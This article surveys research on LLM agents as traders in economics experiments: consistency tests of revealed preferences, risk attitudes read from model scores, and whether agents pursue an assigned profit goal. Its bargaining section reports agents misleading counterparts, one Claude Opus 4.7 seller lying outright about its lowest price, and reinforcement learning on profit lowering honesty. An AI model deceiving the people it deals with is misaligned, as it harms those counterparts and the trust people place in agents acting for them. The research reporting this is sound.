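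Gemini switched more successfully than GPT-5 Mini. It earned an average of 535.5 points a period, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents around it. GPT-5 Mini moved away from 60 more gradually and earned 320.1, while its Qwen rivals earned 405.8. Gemini tried to predict the other agents' forecasts, but its training data may also have helped, since it sometimes referred to the price formula, which was not in its prompt. Even Gemini earned less than half of the 1,300 points available for perfect forecasts.

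Gemini's success also made the market less stable. Bubbles peaked and burst faster with one Gemini agent present than in a market of six Qwen agents. A GPT-5 Mini agent slowed both the rise and the fall.

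## Do the models' own choices reveal stable preferences?

In most of these markets, the experimenter gave the agents a goal, usually profit. When an agent traded badly, it was hard to tell whether it had pursued that goal poorly or pursued something else. Some researchers instead assign no goal. They give a model many choices with no right answer and check whether its selections fit a single ranking of the options.

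### Three rules of consistency

Transitivity, the simplest rule, forbids cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that adding an option should not reverse a preference between the existing ones. If a diner prefers tea to coffee, adding cocoa to the menu should not make her prefer coffee. A stricter version applies to people and models whose choices vary. If a model picks A four times as often as B, it should still do so after a third option worse than both is added. A drop to twice as often violates the stricter version, even though A is still the favourite.

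The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, applies to shopping with a budget. A shopper who buys one basket when she could have afforded another reveals that she likes the first at least as much. If the other basket would have left her with money to spare, she must like the first strictly more, assuming that she always wants more of something. GARP forbids these inferences, or chains of them, from contradicting one another. For example:

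| | Price of tea | Price of coffee | Budget | She buys | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | $1 | $2 | $30 | 8 tea, 11 coffee | $24 |
| Week 2 | $2 | $1 | $30 | 12 tea, 6 coffee | $27 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second basket and kept $6, so she must prefer the first. In week 2 she could have bought the first basket and kept $3, so she must prefer the second. No single ranking of the baskets fits both choices. She buys more of each drink when it is expensive than when it is cheap.

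Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of such choices satisfies GARP if and only if some utility function, a formula that scores every basket, would have led to exactly those choices. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that researchers can therefore test language models without labelling the right answers, and that if a model passes, no further test of the same choices can rule out that it was maximising a utility function.

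### Scoring a contradiction

GARP gives only a pass or a fail, so Afriat also proposed an efficiency index. It treats a basket as affordable only if it costs no more than a fraction e of the budget, and the score is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, an e of 0.95 leaves $28.50, which still covers both the $24 and the $27 basket. Once e falls below 0.9, the $27 basket no longer counts as affordable in week 2, which removes one of the two inferences behind the contradiction. Her index is therefore 0.9, as if she had wasted up to a tenth of her money.

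The index can miss a violation. Suppose she had bought ten of each drink in week 1. That basket costs exactly $30 in both weeks, so the smallest cut in e removes the week 2 inference and she scores a perfect 1. Her choices are still inconsistent, because in week 1 she chose this basket over one that cost $24, and in week 2 she chose that other basket when she could have afforded this one. Andrews shows that exact ties like this almost never occur if the experimenter draws prices at random from a continuous range.

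### Why a cycle can cost money

Suppose a trader owns A and prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. She will pay a cent to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. She then owns A again but has lost three cents, and a dealer can repeat the offers. Economists call this a money pump.

A dealer could also exploit the tea drinker if the two sets of prices kept alternating. He could buy the week 2 basket at week 1 prices for $24 and the week 1 basket at week 2 prices for $27, then sell her each basket for $30 in the week she wants it. He would make $9 out of the $60 she spends, or 15 per cent. Some economists use this percentage instead of Afriat's index because it is above zero whenever GARP fails.

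Inconsistent beliefs can be exploited in the same way. If a model puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent and the chance of no rain at 50 per cent, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and 50 cents for one that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays $1.10 for a certain $1. Andrews also describes a test of whether beliefs and preferences fit together, which a model can fail even if each is consistent by itself. He found no study that had run this test on language models. It would suit the asset-market experiments, where GPT-4o agents forecast rising prices but did not trade in line with their forecasts.

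A person would probably notice by the third swap that she was back where she started, but an LLM agent can detect this only if its prompt includes the earlier swaps.

### The near-perfect scores of 2023

Andrews describes the best-known early test, by Chen and colleagues (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, giving to others, and food. Its average index was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in comparable experiments.

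People often score well below that. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analysed an earlier experiment in which 154 people each divided 50 budgets among three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average index was 0.870. For comparison, *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences* reports an average of 0.60 for 25,000 simulated subjects who chose at random.

These human scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-3.5's, because Chen and colleagues used only two goods and fewer budgets. Ten budgets give 45 pairs of choices that could conflict, while 50 give 1,225, and adding budgets can lower the index but never raise it. Using three or more goods also adds ways to fail, because a longer chain of choices can then contradict itself even when no pair does, whereas with two goods any contradiction includes a conflicting pair.

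A model can also score high without reasoning. One that always spent half its budget on each good would score a perfect 1, because that rule maximizes a simple utility function. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* applies GARP to worms' choices of what to eat and notes that passing the test neither requires nor proves reasoning.

Giving the model a role may make its choices less consistent. According to Andrews, Wen (2025) found that telling a model to act as an economist or a biotechnology expert substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. This matters for every market experiment because a trading prompt always assigns a role. Andrews recommends testing each role separately, since there is no obvious reason for an economist and a biotechnologist to want the same things. People also look less consistent when a test mixes contexts. In *For Love or Reward?*, people's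 choices about giving money to parents and to strangers were close to rational when the two were treated as separate goods, but the violations were much more severe when the choices were pooled.

### Reading preferences from a model's scores

A model's answers to the same question can vary simply because of the temperature setting. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) avoids this problem by looking at the numbers from which the model draws its answer.

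Before a model produces a word, it calculates a score, or logit, for every word it could produce. Buchanan and Foster described two portfolios, labelled A and B, by their expected return and standard deviation (a measure of risk), and ended the prompt with "I choose Option". The next word is then the choice. If the scores for the two labels are u_A and u_B and the temperature is τ, the odds are

P(A) / P(B) = exp((u_A − u_B) / τ)

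With a gap of 2 and a temperature of 1, the model picks A about seven times as often as B. Economists have used the same formula for people since the 1970s, with u representing how much a person values an option and the rest representing random variation. They have to infer u from a person's choices, but they can read it directly from the model.

This works for the seven models in the study whose weights are public. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Buchanan and Foster mostly estimated the odds by asking each question 20 to 50 times. None of the twelve is a reasoning model, and several date from 2024.

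A high score doesn't necessarily show a preference, since a model that tended to write "A" would also get one. Buchanan and Foster therefore ran six tests. They showed each pair of portfolios in both orders and averaged out the effect of position, except when the two portfolios were identical.

| Test | What a consistent model does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 to 1 |
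| Reflexivity | gives two identical portfolios equal odds | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | favours a portfolio with a higher return and less risk | 1 for all |
| Continuity | passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually improves | 1 for all |
| Transitivity | ranks A above C if it ranks A above B and B above C | 0.857 to 1 |
| Independence | keeps the same odds between A and B when a worse option joins them | 0.122 to 0.920 |

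Eleven of the twelve models scored above 0.95 on transitivity. The exception, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed about one chain in seven. Its result comes from 25 answers per question, so some of these failures may be sampling noise in close choices. By this test, the models would be hard to exploit as money pumps.

### Option order and inferior options

The models did much worse when they had to treat identical portfolios alike. Even the best of them, Llama 3.1 8B, split its choices about 58 to 42 on average. Nine models scored below 0.1, meaning they nearly always picked the same label. Most of the open models tended to favour the option listed first.

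Buchanan and Foster write that this bias appears only when the portfolios are exactly the same and therefore has no economic consequence. Their own appendix contradicts this. It counts how often the open models picked the same position after the two portfolios had swapped places, so that position decided the choice:

| Type of choice | Decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0 per cent |
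| Higher return against lower risk | 14 per cent |
| Two portfolios of about equal value to the model | 42 per cent |

So position never overrode an obvious advantage, but it settled one in seven of the ordinary trade-offs between risk and return.

Asking models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased the position bias in all four models tested this way. For Llama 3.1 8B, being listed first had the same effect on the choice as about 4.5 extra percentage points of return without reasoning and about 14 with it. In one of the other models, the bias switched to the second option as it grew. These were ordinary models told to explain themselves. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Tak and colleagues in which models that used additional reasoning broke the standard axioms of choice much less often, so models trained to reason may do better.

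Gemma 4 had the lowest score on the independence test, 0.122, which means that adding a worse portfolio changed the odds between two others roughly fifteenfold. But if the odds fall from 15,000 to one to 1,000 to one, the model still makes the same choice almost every time. The index tends to give lower scores to models with strong preferences because it measures how far the odds move, not whether the favourite changes. This happened in Buchanan and Foster's own training runs, where three copies of a model, trained to have the same attitude to risk but increasingly strong preferences, scored 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50. They conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability shows only when the options are close.

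### How much risk will a model take?

Buchanan and Foster then estimated each model's attitude to risk by fitting a simple formula to its choices. A portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in per cent, has the value

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

A model with a β of zero chooses by average return alone, and one with a higher β gives up more return to avoid risk. All twelve models were risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011.

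Suppose portfolio A returns 6 per cent with a standard deviation of 15, and portfolio B returns 10 per cent with a standard deviation of 30. The bracketed term is 261 for A and 1,000 for B, so B is better if β is below 4/739, or about 0.0054. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, with a β of 0.0033, would choose B about 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. Ministral 3, a small model from the French company Mistral with a β of 0.0114, would choose A about 61 per cent of the time.

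Buchanan and Foster emphasise that risk aversion varies between developers, so a saver's portfolio depends on whose model she asks. It also varies about as much between models from the same developer. β is 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini, and it is 0.008 for Google's Gemma 2 and 0.004 for Gemma 4.

What the models choose can also depend on wording. Buchanan and Foster gave the open models the same choices in two other formats, a compact list and a set of reworded sentences. The table shows β multiplied by 1,000.

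| Model | Original prompt | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.5 | 4.4 | 5.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 11.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.9 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.1 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

Gemma 4 has much the same attitude to risk in all three prompt formats. Ministral is the most risk-averse model in the study with the original prompt, but about as cautious as Gemma 4 with the other two. Changing the layout makes Llama 3.1 8B go from strongly risk-averse to almost indifferent to risk. Llama still passed the transitivity test in every format, so a model can rank options consistently within one prompt without having the same preferences in another.

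### Training a model to have a chosen preference

If a model's attitude to risk doesn't suit its user, training can change it. Buchanan and Foster chose a target β* and calculated the gap in scores that it implies for each pair of portfolios:

target gap = κ · (V_A − V_B)

where κ sets how strongly the model should respond to a difference in value. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting its weights to bring its actual gaps closer to these targets.

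| | Original model | Nearly indifferent to risk | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target β | – | 0.0001 | 0.0045 |
| Measured β | 0.0091 | 0.000087 | 0.00456 |
| Reflexivity | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Independence | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.800 |
| Transitivity | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

In the earlier example, the original model would choose the riskier portfolio B about 47 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, while the two trained versions would choose it about 98 and 61 per cent of the time. Buchanan and Foster state that both targets lie inside the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the measured values. By their standard errors, both fall just outside, but the misses are too small to matter.

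Training only for the chosen attitude to risk did not make the model consistent. A first version of the nearly risk-indifferent model hit its target but scored only 0.606 on identical portfolios and 0.355 on independence. The final versions did better because their training also penalised favouring a position and reacting to an inferior third option.

The tests of the trained models used new portfolios of the same kind as those in the training data. It is an open question whether a model trained this way would also be cautious in an auction.

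Andrews proposes training models to be consistent by penalising any shortfall in Afriat's index, without choosing in advance which preferences they should have. Aguiar and Kashaev object that such a penalty could interfere with training in unexpected ways, and that the index is highly sensitive to experimental design. A model could also avoid the penalty by learning to split every budget evenly. Andrews accepts that a consistent model can have terrible goals, and so wants the penalty to supplement other training.

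### Patience, equality and price wars

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025), in *EconEvals*, used what they call litmus tests to measure three attitudes other than risk that an agent may bring to a market. Unlike a benchmark, a litmus test records which way a model leans without scoring either direction as better. Each test has a reliability score, so that erratic answers aren't mistaken for a preference.

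In a test of patience, each model repeatedly chose between $100 now and a larger sum later. The yearly interest rate that best explained a model's choices was 7.0 per cent for GPT-4o, 8.0 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11.9 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the later sum were $110 in a year's time, GPT-4o would therefore tend to wait and Claude would tend to take the $100. The reliability scores, which reflect how consistent each model's choices were, ranged from 0.76 to 0.88.

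In the test of equality, agents had to assign workers to tasks while considering both the company's revenue and equal pay. On a scale from 0 for pure equality to 1 for pure efficiency, GPT-4o scored 0.07 and Claude 0.16. GPT-4o scored 0.02 when told to care only about equality, so it treated an instruction to balance two goals almost as an instruction to pursue one. It could have given efficiency more weight, because both it and Claude did well when told to pursue either goal alone. Gemini scored 0.33, but it was worse at pursuing a single goal, so its score may not reflect a preference.

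In the third test, two copies of the same model competed by setting prices. GPT-4o, the most patient model, kept prices furthest above the competitive level, and Claude, the least patient, kept them lowest. That fits the theory that patient sellers have more reason to keep prices high, but three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

### Are people any steadier?

Human preferences also shift with the way a question is asked. Suppose one bet offers a near-certain $4 and another a one-in-four chance of $16. Many people choose the safe bet when asked which they would rather have, but name a higher price for the risky one. Psychologists had reported this pattern before the economists David Grether and Charles Plott published the classic demonstration in 1979. Grether and Plott expected it to disappear once they paid subjects real money and controlled for other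 explanations, but it persisted.

Such a preference reversal also allows a money pump. If a woman prefers the safe bet but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $6, a dealer can sell her the long shot for $6, let her swap it for the safe bet, and buy that back for $4, leaving her $2 poorer.

Wording affects people's choices too, so it would be unfair to deny that models have preferences merely because it affects theirs. How reassuring this is depends on how the model is used. A model that stands in for people should make the mistakes people make, and a bias toward whichever option is labeled A is a poor substitute for a human error such as preference reversal. For a model that trades on someone's behalf, what matters is how much money its mistakes cost, whether or not people make the same ones.

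A model's inconsistencies are easier to exploit than a person's. Copies of a model share the same bias, so a trick that works on one will probably work on all of them. A dealer can also find out which order of options favours him by testing the same model thousands of times before he makes a real offer, which he can't do with a human customer.

### Which inconsistencies would cost a trader money?

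Most of these inconsistencies would do little harm in a market like Smith's. Each trader handles one unit and then leaves, so nobody can lead it through a cycle of swaps. The experimenter also assigns the values to make a trader's own tastes irrelevant. Choosing between a gain and a loss is like choosing between portfolios when one is clearly better, and in those portfolio choices the position of the options never decided the outcome.

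Attitude to risk matters even in that market, because a buyer can earn $0.30 now or hold out for a possible $0.79. If changing a prompt's layout can turn a cautious model into a bold one, it can also change how long an agent holds out. Two experiments with the same values and trading rules could then produce different prices because their prompts had different layouts.

An agent's bias toward options in a certain position matters when the other side chooses the options and their order. Suppose an agent is shopping for a laptop and values two about equally, one at $900 and one at $1,100 with a better battery. If it takes whichever is listed first, its owner loses almost nothing by her own standards. But the shop may earn more on the more expensive laptop, and it can list that one first for every customer who uses the same model. It could also add a third laptop that is worse than both, if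 it found that this made agents more likely to choose the one it wants to sell. A rival can't do this in a double auction, where an agent sees only the best bid and the best ask.

A mismatch between the models' choices and the prices they name would be more serious, because a trader has to name prices as well as accept or refuse them. Buchanan and Foster asked the models only to choose between portfolios. The natural next test would be to also ask for a price for each portfolio and check whether the model prices the one it chooses higher.

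## Do LLM agents pursue the value they are assigned?

Smith's method requires a trader to want more of the reward, and to want it more than anything else at stake in the session, but her own tastes don't have to be orderly. An LLM agent is not paid, so only the wording of the prompt gives it a reason to pursue its assigned value, and that value competes with habits from training such as honesty, agreeableness and fairness.

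### What a promise of money does

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether promising money makes a model perform better. It gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. Some prompts offered money for each correct answer, but the offer had no detectable effect. The models had room to improve, since with a neutral prompt they got only 27 per cent of the counting grids and 25 per cent of the sudokus right.

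Money may make a student count more carefully, but the payoff in a trading prompt also determines which action the agent should choose. A model that doesn't work harder for $10 could still choose $10 over $5. So the result is evidence that money doesn't make models work harder, but it isn't evidence that they fail to pursue profit.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, recommend keeping the usual payment rules in the prompt so that results stay comparable with human experiments. They doubt that the rules affect models much, because payment is meant to stop people from answering untruthfully and a model has less reason to do so. Mentioning payment in the prompt did not substantially change how consistently four models divided their budgets. But a model can be consistently generous, so consistency doesn't show that the models were pursuing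 the payment.

### Is following a stated goal enough?

The case for using LLM agents starts from Smith's derivation, in which the trader's satisfaction drops out and she only has to pick the action that earns the most. A broker who has no use for copper can still bid according to her client's limit. If a prompt reliably gets an agent to pick the most profitable action, the experimenter can calculate the agent's demand just as she would a student subject's. Horton and colleagues present the ability to follow instructions as one reason these models are useful. An experimenter can even assign an agent aims that she could hardly give a person, such as caring only about the other side's gain.

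The case against is that agents don't pursue their assigned value reliably. An experimenter who compares two markets assumes that the traders want the same thing in both. If an agent pursues profit as a seller but not as a buyer, or under one wording but not another, a difference between the markets may come from a change in the agent's goal instead of the change in rules. On this view, a goal that an agent follows so unevenly is one of several influences on its behavior, not a preference.

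There is evidence that other influences compete with the value an agent is assigned. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* summarises studies in which models often reject low offers in the ultimatum game, as people do, unless the prompt explicitly tells them to act as rational maximisers. By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was always willing to accept $1 as the responder in that game, yet always gave away $50 when it could divide $100 however it liked. Accepting $1 is consistent with wanting only money, but an agent with that goal would have kept the $100. Both choices could come from an agent that likes both sides to do well and doesn't mind inequality.

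*The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) classifies three other models (o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B) as self-interested by default, and 54.5 per cent of o3-mini's actions as egoistic. An instruction to maximise profit may therefore match what o3-mini would do anyway, whereas it conflicts with GPT-4o's default behaviour.

The first side is right about the standard, because economists using the method have never needed to know why a trader wants money. Whether LLM agents meet that standard is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between models and markets.

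### Does training on profit create a desire for profit?

An obvious remedy is to reward a model for profit during training, but Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that this need not make the model want the reward. Suppose a trainer uses reinforcement learning on a robot, pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to the bin, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot was not thinking about the button, so the presses don't strengthen any thought of seizing it.

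Turner argues that even if training selects the agents that get the most reward, it favors seeking anything that always accompanies the reward just as strongly as seeking the reward itself. If the goal is the only red object in the training environment, an agent that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people chiefly want other things.

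Critics answer that training can produce an agent that does track reward. A simple network that has learned to pull the left of two levers because that one was rewarded will keep pulling left after the rewards are swapped. But a network that receives its past rewards as input, and was trained on many such reversals, can learn to switch after a few failures without further training. Critics also note that a language model is trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so that later training could strengthen existing thoughts about reward.

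Turner limited his claim to one family of training methods and wrote that he had not yet analysed models first pretrained on text. He has since accepted the point about prior knowledge, but he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce agents that prioritise the reward signal.

The argument applies to both the reward in training and the profit in a trading prompt, although the two are different. A model trained to follow instructions does not necessarily have the goal its instructions state. A model trained on bargaining profit may have learned to open with a high price because doing so was profitable during training. An experimenter can test this, as in the lever example, by changing the situation so that opening high loses money.

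### Four aims in one repair market

Erlei and Meub use a repair market to test how far a stated aim controls behaviour. Each market has four sellers and four customers, all run by GPT-5.1. Each customer is equally likely to have a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes only small problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and fixes both. A customer gets 10 minus the price if the problem is solved, still pays the price if it isn't, and gets 1.6 for staying out of the market.

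Each seller posts a low price for the cheap repair and a high price for the expensive one. If no rule prevents it, a seller who cares only about profit does the cheap repair and charges the high price. A customer who expects this has a 50% chance of getting 10, so she should buy only if the high price is 3 or less. At 3, she earns 2 on average and the seller earns 1.

The table compares the four kinds of seller prompt in 16-round markets where customers could not recognise individual sellers. The human figures come from a 2011 experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter. "Undertreated" means a big problem got the cheap repair.

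| Sellers | Customers who bought, per cent | Undertreated, per cent | Overcharged, per cent | Seller's profit | Customer's profit | Efficiency, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | 73 | 79 | 2.36 | 1.21 | 13 |
| No aim | 77 | 100 | 62 | 2.04 | 1.61 | 47 |
| Own payoff | 67 | 100 | 99 | 1.31 | 2.50 | 50 |
| Fairness | 100 | 2 | 4 | −0.01 | 5.55 | 89 |
| Total payoff | 100 | 6 | 7 | −0.82 | 6.23 | 87 |

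Efficiency here is the gain over what participants would earn in total if everyone stayed away, as a share of the largest possible gain. The human figure is understated because human sellers received 1.6 for any round without a customer, which raises the baseline. Without that payment, and on the LLM markets' scale, human efficiency is about 25 per cent.

The cheating figures support the view that stating a goal is enough to make an agent pursue it. As in the single-round markets, one sentence in the prompt almost eliminated cheating, while people cheated at a rate between the agents' lowest and highest. The instruction to maximise one's own payoff is harder to judge because sellers with no stated aim undertreated just as often, so its effect shows only in comparison with the other aims.

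Sellers told to care only about fairness did not split the gains evenly. They earned nothing on average, while their customers earned 5.55. GPT-5.1 seems to have taken fairness to mean honest treatment more than equal payoffs, but it sometimes pursued equal payoffs too, with wasteful results. In the single-round version, these sellers charged about 4 for the cheap repair and 8 for the expensive one. Fixing a small problem with the cheap repair would leave the seller with 2 and the customer with 6, while using the expensive repair unnecessarily would leave each with 2. Some of these sellers did choose the expensive repair when it wasn't needed, and Erlei and Meub think they were trying to reduce the difference in payoffs.

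The sellers that were told to maximise total payoff lost money, which is consistent with understanding their instruction. A price only moves money between seller and customer, so a seller that counts both payoffs equally loses nothing by its own standard when it cuts its price, and the lower price may attract a customer.

Sellers told to maximise their own payoff also had trouble making a profit. In single-round markets, they set the high price at about 7, so they attracted no customers and earned nothing. Any of them could have offered a high price of 3 and made a small profit from customers who expected to be cheated. Low profit alone therefore doesn't show that an agent was pursuing a different goal, since it may have pursued the assigned one badly.

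### Bargainers who gained from knowing less

The sellers in the repair market could only set prices and choose treatments. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) lets agents talk, so they can mislead each other. A buyer and a seller haggle over a cheap grocery item for up to six rounds. In each round, both send a message and name a price, under the midpoint rule from Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. The buyer's value always exceeds the seller's cost, so a deal is always worthwhile. Depending on the condition, both agents, one of them or neither knows the other's value or cost. An agent that doesn't know the exact figure is given a range.

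Five models each bargained against copies of themselves, with 80 negotiations per condition. Nearly all ended in a deal. The table gives the buyer's share of the surplus.

| Buyer's share, per cent | Both know | Only seller knows | Only buyer knows | Neither knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 70 | 32 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 69 | 35 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 66 | 37 | 49 |
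| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 59 | 33 | 44 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 | 58 | 35 | 40 |

With every model, the less-informed side got more of the surplus, although theory predicts that the better-informed side gets most of it. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the less-informed side opening with an extreme price and the better-informed side then conceding towards it.

The whole pattern would arise if each agent opened at the most favourable price the other side might accept, and both then conceded at the same pace. For a bag of rice, the seller's cost lies between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's value between $2.10 and $3.00. Suppose the actual cost is $1.65 and the actual value is $2.55. If only the seller knows the other side's number, the seller opens at $2.55 and the buyer at $1.20. They meet at about $1.88, which gives the buyer 75 per cent of the surplus. If only the buyer knows, the buyer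 opens at $1.65 and the seller at $3.00, and the buyer gets 25 per cent. If both or neither know, they split the surplus evenly. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it shows how an agent could use its information in every negotiation and lose money by doing so.

The prompt may also have weakened the agents' pursuit of profit. The published template gives each agent a limit and a persona but no instruction to maximise profit, and the rice seller's persona even aims for "a modest profit". The results therefore don't show how these agents would have bargained if clearly told to earn as much as possible from their induced value.

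The agents were willing to mislead each other to get a better deal. GPT-5.2 read the conversations and scored honesty from 0, for outright lies about one's limit, to 4, for helping the other side at one's own expense. A score of 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading. Agents that knew more than their opponents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they typically misled without quite lying. Some lied outright, such as a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that claimed it couldn't go below $2.30 for a loaf of bread that cost it $1.32. The uninformed agents scored slightly above the midpoint for credulity, between 2.2 and 2.7, yet they still got the better deals. GPT-5.2 was the only judge and also one of the bargainers, so the scores are better for comparing conditions than for measuring honesty exactly.

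### Stronger, less honest, and not always richer

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then used two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and CISPO, to train a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The reward was the model's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. In the condition it had trained in, the trained buyer moved prices in its favour by about 45 per cent of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. The trained seller moved prices in its favour by 35 or 47 per cent of the surplus, depending on the method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. Rewarding profit was enough to weaken whatever honesty the model had learned before, even though nobody rewarded the agents for lying.

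The seller trained with CISPO raised its average price above the buyer's value, so the untrained buyer lost money on average, even though its prompt included its limit and the option to always buy elsewhere at that price. Assigning the buyer a value was not enough to make it refuse losing trades, which is the weakest test of rationality.

The trained sellers also provide a test of Turner's argument, because they learned in only one of the four conditions, where the seller knew the buyer's limit but the buyer did not know the seller's. The table shows the change from the untrained model in all four, in percentage points of the surplus.

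| Who knows the other's limit | Price per deal, GRPO | Seller's profit, GRPO | Price per deal, CISPO | Seller's profit, CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seller (as in training) | +34.5 | +31.3 | +47.2 | +18.4 |
| Both | +37.0 | +37.0 | +48.1 | +29.5 |
| Only the buyer | +33.4 | −5.5 | +42.9 | −4.2 |
| Neither | +47.7 | −10.2 | +48.9 | −28.4 |

The sellers got higher prices in every setting, but their profit fell when they didn't know the buyer's limit. A higher price means more profit on each completed deal, so the drop must come from deals that failed. The sellers seem to have learned a habit of asking for more, which was rewarded in training and continued when it no longer raised profit. An agent pursuing profit would have asked for less when it didn't know the buyer's limit, though a small model might have been pursuing profit and misjudged the risk.

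The trained buyers are a counterexample, since their profit rose in all four conditions, but their habit may simply have suited the new conditions better. When one copy of the model was trained in both roles, it affected prices two to three times as much when selling as when buying. Two such copies trading with each other closed fewer deals than the untrained model did. When they were trained with CISPO and only the buyer was informed, the share of the surplus they realised fell from 90 to 83 per cent.

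### How an experimenter could check

The simplest check is to change the assigned value and see whether the bids follow. An agent that always bids 90 per cent of its value would pass, so the experimenter should also change something that alters the best bid but not the value, such as the auction's payment rule. GPT-4o hardly responded to a change in that rule. An agent that wants as much as possible should also make the same choices when every payoff is multiplied by the same number, but *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that very small payoffs changed how agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it.

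Swapping roles is easy in Smith's market because the two sides are symmetric. A buyer with a value of $2.50 and a seller with a cost of $1.50 can each earn 50 cents at the equilibrium price of $2.00. If the same model regularly accepts 20 cents as a buyer but holds out for 60 as a seller, something besides the profit instruction must be influencing its behavior. The experimenter should also reverse which side the prompt describes first, in case the order causes the difference.

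Rewording a prompt can change the goal a model pursues, and a consistency test can miss the change. When Wang and colleagues gave four models personas that varied in age, gender, occupation and other traits, none of the personas significantly changed how consistent the models' budget choices were. But in games about sharing, trust in others' contributions and risk, the personas significantly changed what the models chose in 36 per cent of comparisons. Offering a list of options instead of asking for a number did so in 55 per cent. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, models often reversed their behaviour when the prompt switched from English to Vietnamese.

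The most direct way to measure a habit that competes with the assigned value, such as splitting gains equally, is to vary how much money the agent gives up by following it. Suppose a seller has a cost of $1.00, and a buyer with a value of $3.40 has agreed to pay either $2.20 or $2.40. The lower price gives each side $1.20, but choosing it costs the seller 20 cents. The experimenter tells the agent to maximise its own profit, then repeats the choice with the higher price set anywhere from $2.30 to $3.30, so that an equal split costs the seller between 10 cents and $1.10. An agent that pursues only profit always takes the higher price, while one that makes careless errors sometimes takes $2.20, with no clear cut-off. If the agent takes $2.20 until doing so costs 50 cents and then stops, the habit outweighs profit only up to about that amount. The experimenter can then design a market in which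 the profits are large enough to outweigh the habit, as Smith did when he added five cents to every trade.

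## Do the findings hold when agents trade for real people?

A seller in Smith's market was given her cost on a card, and an LLM agent in a laboratory market is given it in a prompt. An agent selling a bicycle for a real person, whom economists call its principal, is not given a value. It has to work out what the bicycle is worth to the owner, her homegrown value, from what she says.

Suppose a lamp is worth $35 to a woman, but her agent estimates from a short chat that it is worth $60 to her. If the agent buys it for $40, it has gained $20 by its own reckoning, and she has lost $5. Let v be the lamp's worth to her, w the agent's estimate and p the price. Her gain is

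v − p = (w − p) − (w − v)

which here is 20 − 25. Laboratory experiments measure only the first bracket, because the number in the prompt is the value and the second bracket is zero. When the value is homegrown, an excellent bargainer can still leave its principal worse off.

The experimenter also no longer knows everyone's values, which she needs to calculate allocative efficiency. She has to ask people, and they may not know or may exaggerate. A seller who would accept $20 may say $30 so that his agent holds out for more. The experimenter can remove this incentive by drawing a price at random and buying the item at that price if the price is at least the seller's stated minimum. The seller then does best to be honest because, as in a second-price auction, the number he states doesn't affect the price. But this would be laborious for hundreds of used goods, and it would take many of them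 off the market.

### An office market with real belongings

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, let agents trade the belongings of 69 employees who volunteered from its San Francisco office (Anthropic, *Project Deal*, 2026).

1. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave.
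2. The answers went into a system prompt for that person's agent.
3. A program on the company's messaging platform called on the agents at random. An agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal, and its principal could not step in.
4. At the end, people met and handed over the goods. Each had started with $100, which Anthropic paid out as a gift card after adding their sales and subtracting their purchases.

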